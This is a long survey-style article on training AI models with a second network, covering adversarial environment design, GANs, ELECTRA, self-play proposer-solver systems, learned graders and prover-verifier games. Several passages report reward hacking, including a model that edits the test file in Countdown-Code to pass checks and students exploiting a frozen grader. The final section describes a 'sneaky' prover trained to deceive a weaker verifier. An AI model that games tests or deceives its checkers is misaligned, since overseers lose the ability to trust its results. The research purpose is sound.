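People who train agents in simulation have to decide what the simulated world should contain. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), hands part of that work to an adversary that places the walls, the goal and the starting point of a maze. If the adversary's reward were simply the agent's failure, it could wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same mazes and rewards the adversary for the difference:

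regret = antagonist's score − primary agent's score

Both agents score zero on an impossible maze, so the adversary gains nothing from making one. The adversary has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the primary agent can't.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people, which the agents had never seen:

| Training mazes | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
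|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary rewarded only for failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

In a separate experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. An adversary rewarded only for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training once it was allowed as much strength as the robot, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

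These results show better transfer to new mazes and possibly less human work, but no saving in compute. PAIRED trains three networks, and the antagonist alone roughly doubles the compute needed to run the agents. Designing the adversary also took effort. A version that filled in the maze square by square did far worse, probably because its first random mazes were usually impossible to solve and gave neither agent anything to learn.

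### A discriminator that already knows about pictures

The largest speed-up among these older results is in *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021). An ordinary discriminator has to learn what pictures contain while it learns to spot fakes. Projected GAN gives it features from a frozen image classifier, mixed by fixed random weights, so it only has to learn to spot fakes. On photographs of churches, Projected GAN beat StyleGAN2's best FID after 1.1 million training images, compared with 88 million for StyleGAN2. On the same hardware, this took less than 3 hours instead of 5 days. Training was therefore about 40 times faster, half the 80-fold saving in images.

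Both systems had an opponent, however, so the comparison measures the value of a better-informed opponent. Sauer and colleagues also found that adding strong pretrained features without other changes let the discriminator dominate and left the generator with vanishing gradients. They avoided this by mixing the features and using four discriminators at different scales. The 3 hours don't include training the classifier, though anyone can download a trained one.

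### ELECTRA: a second network without opposition

The experiments so far add a second network and make it an opponent at the same time. ELECTRA, a method for training language models to understand text, makes it possible to separate the two changes. The usual method at the time, BERT, hid about 15% of the words in a passage and trained a network to predict them. The network processed the whole passage but learned only from its predictions of the hidden words.

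In *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020), a small generator fills in hidden words with plausible guesses, so "the pilot landed the plane" might become "the pilot boarded the plane". A larger discriminator predicts whether each word is original or replaced. The discriminator is the main model, and the generator is discarded after training. The pair resembles a GAN, but the generator is trained to guess the hidden words correctly, as BERT is, rather than to fool the discriminator.

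Clark and colleagues included the generator when they counted compute. They gave BERT more steps to make up for its cheaper ones and compared the results on GLUE, a set of language tasks:

| Model size | Steps: BERT / ELECTRA | Extra cost per ELECTRA step | GLUE: BERT | GLUE: ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.45 million / 1 million | 45% | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| Base | 1 million / 766,000 | 31% | 82.2 | 85.1 |
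| Large | 464,000 / 400,000 | 16% | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The small ELECTRA model scored 76.0 after 125,000 steps, an eighth of its training, which beat the fully trained small BERT. By the break-even rule, the speed-up is at least (1,450,000 × c) / (125,000 × 1.45c), or 8. The large ELECTRA model did about as well as RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, with less than a quarter of the compute, though the two had somewhat different training data.

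The generator helped mainly by making every word useful for training, and this denser signal accounted for most of the gain. When the discriminator learned only from the 15% of words that the generator had filled in, its score fell from 85.0 to 82.4, barely above BERT's 82.2. Another variant, which had to predict the original word at every position, scored 84.3. That variant also needs a generator, because without replacements the model could just copy the visible words.

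Clark and colleagues then trained the generator to maximise the discriminator's loss, which required reinforcement learning because words are discrete. The adversarial generator guessed 58% of hidden words correctly, compared with 65% for the ordinary one, and put most of its probability on a single word at each position, a form of mode collapse. Discriminators trained with it beat BERT but did worse than those trained with the ordinary generator.

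The experiment shows that a second network can save a lot of compute without opposing the first. But the adversarial generator may have done badly because reinforcement learning was a poor way to train it, so the results don't prove that opposition itself is harmful.

ELECTRA also shows that the partner's difficulty matters even when the partner isn't trained to beat the learner. Generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator worked best, and larger ones gave worse results. When a fully trained, frozen generator supplied the replacements, the discriminator sometimes learned only to give the most common answer, unless it started from the generator's weights. Training the two together avoided this because the generator began weak and improved gradually. So some of the benefit that people attribute to an opponent may come from having a partner that improves at the right pace.

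### Recent comparisons

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 count the partner's full compute and compare the result with well-tuned training without a partner. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to solve as many as possible of 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second copy of the model wrote simpler versions of the unsolved problems, and a third, which stayed fixed, scored those versions for relevance and clarity. The researchers tuned three ordinary reinforcement learning methods and used the best as the baseline.

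Bailey and colleagues measured compute by the number of outputs the models generated and fitted a curve to each run to estimate where it would level off. The estimated ceiling was 7% higher with the problem-writer, and that run passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. The estimates moved by only about 1.1% when parts of the data were left out, so the difference is probably real. However, counting outputs treats a short problem and a long proof as equal, and it leaves out the updates that train the problem-writer. The result is therefore better evidence that a problem-writer raises a model's ceiling than that it makes learning faster. The problem-writer also required human work during a long test run, when the team repeatedly read its problems and rewrote the scoring instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

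Other recent experiments tested whether the partner that writes the problems has to keep learning. Bailey and colleagues found that a frozen partner was worse, because the solver soon had little left to learn from its problems. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reported a consistent drop in performance across models and benchmarks when the partner was frozen. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), a frozen partner brought limited gains and made some results worse. Making a frozen partner larger can only partly compensate for its lack of training. *INFUSER* (2026) compared a co-trained partner of 8 billion weights with a frozen one of 32 billion. The smaller one produced better solvers in mathematics and coding and trailed by 0.3 points in general reasoning. These experiments are good evidence for co-training, but comparing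 solvers after equal numbers of steps ignores the computation saved by not updating a frozen partner.

Training with a partner that also learns can take a lot of computation. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is about language models that answer questions by searching for documents. In an earlier system, Dr. Zero, the proposer's reward for each question depends on how hard it is for the current solver, so the solver has to attempt every question several times.

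Qian and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer for difficulty. They instead rewarded it when a frozen model found the right answer more likely given all the supporting passages than given any shortcut, such as a single passage. Each update of the proposer ran 7.4 to 9.6 times faster than in Dr. Zero, and accuracy on questions that require several documents rose by 1.7 to 9.5 points across five base models. The whole run sped up by less, because the solver still has to train. As with ELECTRA, the second network worked better when it wasn't trained as an opponent. But the new system also builds its questions from a database of linked facts, so the gains can't all be credited to the change of reward.

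Two other systems still train the proposer but give it a training signal that is more useful or takes less compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks whose gradients move the solver in the same direction as those of a set of reference tasks. In Lean proving, it matched a proposer rewarded for difficulty while using 40% fewer GPU-hours. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) found that training a proposer on live feedback for 30 steps took 53,664 solver attempts. The proposer improved more than twice as much when the live feedback was replaced by a small network that predicted each task's usefulness, trained on 22,592 attempts collected beforehand. Both papers compare one partner with another, so they show how to reduce p or use it better, but not that having a partner is better than having none.

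## What happens when one language model sets problems for another?

The proposer starts each round by writing a task, such as "What does this program print if the input is 7?" A program or a judge model checks that the task is usable and, where possible, works out the answer. The solver makes several attempts, and a grader marks them. Reinforcement learning then updates both models. The solver is rewarded for each correct attempt, while the proposer's reward depends on how many attempts were correct.

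In this loop, the *data gate* determines which tasks may enter training, and a separate grader determines which answers earn a reward. For example, a program that prints the current time has no fixed answer. A gate could reject it, but if it got into the training data, even a flawless grader could not give a useful reward.

### Why half-solved tasks teach the most

Most of the systems in this section compare the solver's attempts at a task using a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result less likely. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a share p of the attempts succeed, the variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), and the standard deviation is its square root. For eight attempts:

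| Successes | Variance | Push on each success | Push on each failure | Average size of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 7 | 0.11 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.11 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If a solver gets a task right in seven of eight attempts, the variance of its rewards is less than half what it would be with four successes. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average size of the advantage is still about two thirds as large. Setting tasks that the solver gets right exactly half the time therefore matters less than avoiding tasks it always or never gets right.

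*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same rule. The distance between the solver's current behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a fixed training setting, and this minimum is largest at p = 0.5. However, the minimum applies to how much the solver has left to learn and doesn't measure how much it will learn from one task. The argument also assumes that the answer key is right.

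Designers have implemented the rule with quite different rewards for the proposer. The table compares the rewards in R-Zero, AZR from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and PasoDoble from *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*. It leaves out the terms that discourage repetitive tasks.

| Share of attempts that succeed | AZR | R-Zero | PasoDoble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
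| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only R-Zero aims for tasks that the solver gets right half the time. The other two give the highest reward for the hardest task that the solver can still sometimes do, but PasoDoble gives no reward if the solver's success rate is 20% or lower, on the assumption that the answer key is probably wrong.

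### Absolute Zero: one model in both roles

In AZR, a single language model writes and solves tasks about short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. When solving, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits some examples. When proposing tasks of the first two types, the model writes only the program and the input. Python then runs the program to get the output, so the model doesn't have to work it out. A filter rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

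Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, then averaged the scores for the two subjects. A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points and its coding average by 5.0, although it had practised only on code. The best earlier model scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. AZR reached 46.8 from that version, so its self-made tasks came within two points of the curated problems.

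AZR helped larger starting models more. The model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, the one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and the one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On program-reading tests similar to the training tasks, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest had levelled off. Llama 3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from AZR, compared with 4.5 from training on curated problems. Its AZR run also produced some alarming reasoning.

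Variety seems to have mattered more than a trained proposer. Leaving the proposer's role untrained lowered the general 7B model's score by 1.4 points. Not showing the proposer its past tasks, which new tasks must differ from, lowered it by 3.0, and practising only output prediction lowered it by 3.5. AZR uses one set of weights for both roles, so training the solver also changed the "untrained" proposer. The first result therefore need not contradict the evidence that frozen proposers do worse.

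### Two models without an outside answer key

R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer called the Challenger and a solver, and doesn't use Python. The Challenger first trains for five steps against the frozen solver, then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The system keeps only the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the key, and the solver trains on those for 15 steps.

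Three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 49.2 to 54.7. The 4B model gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first round, and questions from an untrained Challenger were enough to raise its score by 1.8 points. The 4B model's score fell to 46.5 in a fourth round.

The answer keys got worse as the questions got harder. GPT-4o's answers, used as the reference, matched 79% of the keys after the first round and 63% after the third. The half-solved rule makes this worse because it selects questions on which the solver's answers conflict, where a vote is least reliable. But wrong keys don't fully explain why the models got worse. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline when about 71% of its keys were right, while the 4B model kept improving until the share fell to about 49%. Huang and colleagues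 suspect that training only on self-made data also reduced variety or amplified the models' biases.

PasoDoble resembles a GAN more closely. Its two models have largely opposed rewards and learn in the same run, though no gradient passes between them. The proposer reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. How often the solver's attempts match that answer is a rough check on whether it is correct. GPT-5 mini confirmed about 73% of the proposer's answers when more than 20% but not all of the solver's attempts matched, and only 31% when 20% or fewer did.

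Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.3 to 51.2. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised it to 41.5, and self-play then added 9.7 points. Training the two models in alternating blocks gave nearly the same final score, 50.3. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, gained almost nothing over its base version. Progress lasted longer than in R-Zero, which improved for three rounds, or 45 solver steps. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, accuracy on one benchmark rose quickly for 120 steps, then fluctuated, and peaked at step 360.

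R-Zero and PasoDoble each also tested a single model in both roles. R-Zero's single model peaked at 47.3 after one round, compared with 49.1 for the pair, and the single model's answer keys were less accurate from the start. PasoDoble's single model reached 35.1, compared with 38.3 for two models of the same size. The argument about shared blind spots needed these controlled comparisons, although the pairs also had twice as many weights to train.

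### Longer runs and longer tasks

In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a learned judge scores the solver's answers, so the proposer can set open-ended tasks such as writing. The system trains the solver on the tasks whose answers get the most varied scores, which adapts the half-solved rule to scores between 0 and 1. The judge also keeps learning from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it.

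J-Zero improved for ten rounds, or 150 solver steps, while R-Zero peaked at the second round in the same tests. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, the final averages were:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, judge that keeps learning | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The run with the frozen judge improved about as much as the run with the updated judge for three rounds and then levelled off, so updating the judge probably prolonged the improvement. But even with the judge frozen, J-Zero kept about two thirds of its lead over R-Zero on checkable tasks. J-Zero's judge began as a reward model, a network already trained to score answers, and R-Zero had no such model. Chu and colleagues describe the method as learning from zero data, which is true of the tasks, but the judge had already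 been trained on data.

*Explorer-Zero* deals with tasks that take many actions, such as using several apps to settle a shared bill. A proposer that only reads a description of the apps may set an impossible task. Explorer-Zero's proposer therefore explores the environment and carries out its own task first, much as Alice had to before handing over to Bob. The system saves the final state as the answer key and some intermediate states as checkpoints. A solver that fails the whole task still gets credit for the checkpoints it reached, so GRPO can learn from a group of failed attempts if some got further than others.

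On AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, training on a proposer's tasks raised the share of tasks that a model with 30 billion weights completed from 25.2% to 59.7%. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's human-made training tasks raised it to 62.7%. When the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, the model reached only 29.5%. Exploration raised this to 45.8%, and adding checkpoints raised it to 59.7%. AppWorld's creators spent five months generating its data, so using a proposer could save a lot of human work, though people still have to build the apps.

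### New ability or better use of old ability?

A higher score can mean that a model has learned something new, or that it now does reliably what it could already do some of the time. For mathematics, the evidence fits the second explanation better, although Zhao and colleagues present their results as general reasoning skills emerging without curated data.

With right-or-wrong rewards, each update can only strengthen solutions that the solver already sometimes finds. Over many updates, the solver could still learn to find solutions it couldn't find at first, as each update brings slightly harder tasks within reach.

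In an experiment with PasoDoble's 1.7B model, the solver got a random reward for any answer in the right format and nothing for any other answer. Its average score rose from 24.6 after the initial fine-tuning to 32.2, and with the real reward it reached 38.3. More than half of the gain under the real reward therefore needed no information about which answers were right, although *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* reports the six-point shortfall as a large loss.

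The proposer also seems to draw on memory. When PasoDoble's proposer worked without passages to read, the share of its questions that Qwen3-1.7B could complete word for word, given the first 80% of each question, rose from 22% at the start to 31% after 200 steps. With passages, the share fell from 15% to 12%.

Long tasks provide stronger evidence that self-play can teach new abilities. The 30B AppWorld model scored 69.2% after training by self-play and then on human-made tasks, 6.6 points more than after training on the human-made tasks alone. On ScienceWorld, a text-based science environment, a 4B model gained 13.6 points in the same way. However, the combined runs had 200 extra training steps, so the improvement may come partly from more practice. A direct test would be to give the original model hundreds of attempts at each problem and check whether it ever succeeds. The main scores for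 AZR, R-Zero and PasoDoble measure how often a single attempt succeeds, so they can't show whether an ability is new.

### When nothing checks the tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the data gate or the reward keeps self-play stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver on predicting the output of Python programs. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreement, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. They rewarded the proposer for difficulty, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. With the gate on, a program entered training only if it ran and gave the same output twice, while with the gate off, anything in a readable format could enter.

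They reran the seven configurations on a matching task in a made-up language with 15 operators. The model could not have seen this language before. Every program in it returns a single whole number.

| Proposer's difficulty measured against | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
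| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | *0.14* | *0.53* |

On Python, every run with the gate learned, and every run without it ended far below where it started. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default when either the gate or the reward's grounding in reality fails. The table supports a narrower claim, because the agreement reward is calculated without the correct answers and still worked with the gate on.

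Without the gate, the agreement reward led the solver to agree on wrong answers. Suppose ten of 16 attempts give the right output and the other six give six different wrong ones. Each right answer earns 10/16, or about 0.63, and each wrong one earns 1/16, so the reward favours the right answer. But 16 copies of the same wrong answer earn 1 each, the highest possible reward. Once all the attempts agree, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so it can't correct the mistake. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the agreement reward and the true accuracy was close to its maximum of 1. Ambiguous tasks earned more than clean ones because the solver could agree on them most easily.

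The solvers with a truthful reward failed for another reason. Their training data filled up with programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python lists a set. The "true" output of such a program can change from run to run, so the reward carries little information. The twin language can't produce such programs, which is why the same two configurations stayed near their starting accuracy there. With 150 test problems, the standard error of each twin-task score is about 0.04, so 0.50 and 0.58 are hard to distinguish from 0.53. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large to be sampling noise, so false consensus doesn't depend on the quirks of Python.

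Of the two ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the one whose proposer had access to true outputs collapsed into false consensus in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the informed proposer's clean, well-structured tasks, on which the solver can easily learn to agree, and to a solver reward that doesn't require the agreed answer to be right. With the gate on, the same proposer and solver reward reached 0.67. A capable proposer can therefore speed up failure as well as learning, depending on what the rest of the system filters out. The evidence for the speed difference is thin, however. It comes from one pair of runs, and on the twin task the run with the informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

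Small failures of the gate were hard to notice from test scores. When the gate let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. At 20%, test accuracy was still 0.651, but at 40% it was 0.004. Even then, the average over several kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so the collapse could not be detected from that average alone.

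In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy after 500 steps was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a gate that stayed strict throughout. This is odd, because the same leak from the start had done almost no harm. Results may therefore vary a good deal between runs.

R-Zero's filter is weaker than this gate because it relies on agreement among the solver's own answers, with no outside check that a question has a definite answer. Its falling label accuracy fits the pattern, though Pu and colleagues did not test it. Even with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposed tasks still qualified late in training, mainly because few matched the solver's level, and learning stalled once the solver had worked through the stored tasks. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

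## Can a second network take the place of the grader?

Running a program in a Python interpreter shows what it prints, but no program can reliably determine whether a poem is good or a bug fix is easy to read. For tasks like these, developers usually train a reward model on examples of people's preferences, then freeze it and train the primary model to score well. The primary model often finds answers that score well without being good, which is a form of reward hacking. If the scoring network keeps training during the run, it can learn to give such answers lower scores.

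*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen grader with one that kept learning. Smaller "student" models were trained to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using only the text of its answers. The grader, called a discriminator, learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answer to each prompt above the student's, and the student's reward was the score of its own answer. With a frozen discriminator, reward hacking appeared after about 300 steps. The student's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and no longer resembled the teacher's. With a discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. On the main test, scored by GPT-4o, the largest student (14 billion weights) got 52.1, compared with 50.6 after plain imitation and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat.

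### From imitation learning to text

The idea goes back to generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. Suppose an agent has to learn to drive from recordings of an expert. A discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's driving from the expert's, and the agent gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its driving as the expert's.

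Early attempts to train text generators with a discriminator had limited success. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) note in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that these attempts mostly used reinforcement learning to work around words being discrete, and that they trained only small models. A single score for a whole passage doesn't show which words revealed that a machine wrote it. Small models also probably wrote such poor text that a discriminator could reject nearly all of it, which left few differences in score to learn from.

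Current language models can already write fluently before adversarial training, but Chi and colleagues still gave both networks a warm-up. The student copied the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, while the discriminator practised on the same prompts. Without the student's warm-up, the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 50.8 to 49.7. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 that imitation alone achieved.

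### Learning without a verifier

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used a learned critic even for mathematics, where they could compare it with a verifier, a program that checks answers. In their method, RARO, one language model serves as both the primary model, which answers questions, and the critic. The critic is given the primary model's answer and an expert's, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the primary model gets 1 when the critic picks the wrong one. Both get a partial reward for a tie. In the mathematics runs, the critic's reward for a tie was between 0.52 and 0.60, slightly more than the 0.5 it could expect from guessing.

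As the primary model approaches the expert's level, a critic shown a single answer can only guess whether the model or the expert wrote it, which makes the reward noisy. Having the critic compare answers solves this problem.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In Countdown, the task is to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a broad collection of mathematics problems.

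| Task and model size | Imitating expert answers | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion weights | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO came within about 3 points of the verifier on Countdown but trailed it by 7 to 10 points on DeepMath. This is probably because checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. A learned critic therefore seems to come closest to a verifier on tasks where a verifier is easy to write anyway. RARO still needs an expert's answer to every training question.

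Poetry is closer to the intended use. With GPT-5 as the judge, the largest RARO model's poems beat the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after plain imitation. No people judged the poems, so some of this gain may reflect GPT-5's biases as a judge.

### Adding a discriminator to a verifier

A verifier may also exist but check only part of what people want. When reinforcement learning rewards a model only for passing tests, the model often fixes a bug by rewriting the whole program. The new program may pass, but it is of little use to a programmer who wanted a small correction. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, kept the tests and added a discriminator that compares the model's fixes with human ones. Each training step works as follows:

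1. The primary model writes eight fixes for each buggy program.
2. The verifier runs the tests, and any fix that fails gets a reward of 0.
3. The discriminator reads the problem, the buggy program and the fix, without the model's reasoning, and estimates the probability that a person wrote the fix. For a fix that passes the tests, this probability is the reward.
4. GRPO updates the primary model using these rewards.
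5. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of human fixes and model fixes.

The reward in step 3 has to be positive. Under GAN theory, the reward could also be log(D/(1 − D)), where D is the discriminator's probability, but this is negative whenever D is below 0.5. The model would then get a higher reward for failing the tests, which gives 0, than for passing them with a fix that looks machine-made.

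Damani and colleagues added three safeguards to keep the discriminator useful:

- **It trains only on model answers that pass the verifier.** Otherwise it could succeed by spotting broken code. That skill would be wasted, because broken code gets no reward anyway.
- **Half of the model answers it trains on are recent, and half are a random sample of all earlier passing answers.** This keeps the discriminator from forgetting old faults, which the primary model could then bring back.
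- **It stops updating while its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or more.** Otherwise it could become too good for the primary model to learn from, as happens with image generators.

Other experiments support keeping old answers. When Cai and colleagues removed them from RARO, the smallest model's DeepMath score fell from 41.3 to 35.4, no better than plain imitation. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that training without old answers can go wrong. If a student's bad answers shift from invented facts to unhelpful refusals, a discriminator trained only on the latest answers learns little about invented facts, although the student may produce them again. Ma and colleagues repeated the GPT-5-Chat imitation experiment but used answers from earlier versions of the student in half of the discriminator's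 comparisons. Average scores rose by 1 to 2 points for the same amount of discriminator training. The discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once during training, compared with six times without the old answers.

In the bug-fixing experiment, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with the tests alone, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Training with the discriminator alone also kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. This seems to conflict with RARO's results, but RARO's critic reasons before it decides and sees the expert's answer alongside the model's, while this discriminator judges one program at a time without written reasoning. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered RARO's score on DeepMath from 41.3 to 35.9, so reasoning may explain part of the difference.

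The second task was story writing, where the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one. Training with both the verifier and the discriminator raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a different, stronger judge. Training with the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. This is mode collapse, and a discriminator counters it because it can recognize the model's stories by a feature that appears too often.

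The discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length, and the primary model's stories swung between long and short. The researchers therefore still had to decide which qualities the discriminator should compare.

The third task tested reward hacking directly. In Countdown-Code, the model returns two files, one with its solution to an arithmetic puzzle and one with the test that checks it. The model can cheat by changing the test, which it is supposed to leave alone. Here the discriminator learned from answers by another language model, o4-mini, instead of human ones, and o4-mini had cheated in 10% of them. With rewards from the test alone, the model stopped trying to solve the puzzles and changed the test instead. The cheating rate stayed above 96% even with a penalty for drifting from its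 starting behaviour. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

Multiplying the two rewards was important here. Suppose the discriminator gives honest answers a probability of 0.5 and cheating answers 0.05, honest answers solve the puzzle 20% of the time, and cheating always passes the test. The average rewards are then:

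| | Honest attempt | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Test result + probability | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 |
| Test result × probability | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

Adding the rewards favours cheating even when the discriminator has detected it, whereas multiplying them favours honest attempts, by a margin that grows as the model gets better at the puzzles. In the experiment, adding the rewards did much worse than multiplying them on Countdown-Code, but the choice made little difference in bug fixing.

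The method depends on good examples. Cheating in one example out of ten did little harm, but if most of the examples had contained cheating, the discriminator would have classified cheating as normal. Damani and colleagues also say their safeguards reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

### Learning to catch planted errors

A grader can also be the primary model. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can catch a wrong step even when the final answer is right. Training one usually requires people to label individual steps, which is expensive, and a fixed set of labelled errors doesn't get harder as the model improves. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) instead trained a generator to supply the errors by rewriting correct steps from worked solutions as wrong ones that still look right.

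The reward model earns 1 for judging a step correctly and loses 1 for misjudging it. The generator's rewards are:

| Rewritten step | Reward model accepts it | Reward model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +1 | 0 |
| Still correct | −1 | −1 |

The penalty in the bottom row keeps the generator from returning correct steps. The two networks train in turns of five updates each. Half of the steps the reward model trains on are correct, and the rest come from current and past versions of the generator, again to prevent forgetting.

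One example shows how the errors became subtler. A die is numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found that the chance is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it gave the two cases equal weight and answered 1/4. Even first rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the right answer is (1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

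This system doesn't need people to label steps, but it still needs a grader. A program compares each rewritten step with the original and checks, among other things, whether the algebra is equivalent and the numbers agree. It can do this only because the training problems come with worked solutions.

Juneja and colleagues used the finished reward model to guide four larger language models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier process reward model, although an unweighted average of the scores they list gives about 2.3. Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for the earlier method. They also used the reward model to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct final answers raised Gemma-3-12B's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 76.8 to 80.0, while rewards from the new model raised it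 to 86.8.

The reward model often failed to notice when a proof used a theorem whose conditions weren't met. For example, it accepted a proof that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely managed to produce errors of this kind, which would mean that both networks had the same weakness.

### Provers and verifiers

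People may eventually have to check work by models more capable than themselves. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier stood in for a person and was typically pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

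The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky role deliberately trains a model to deceive, which carries its own risks. The verifier trains on solutions already marked right or wrong, including sneaky ones from earlier rounds, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution.

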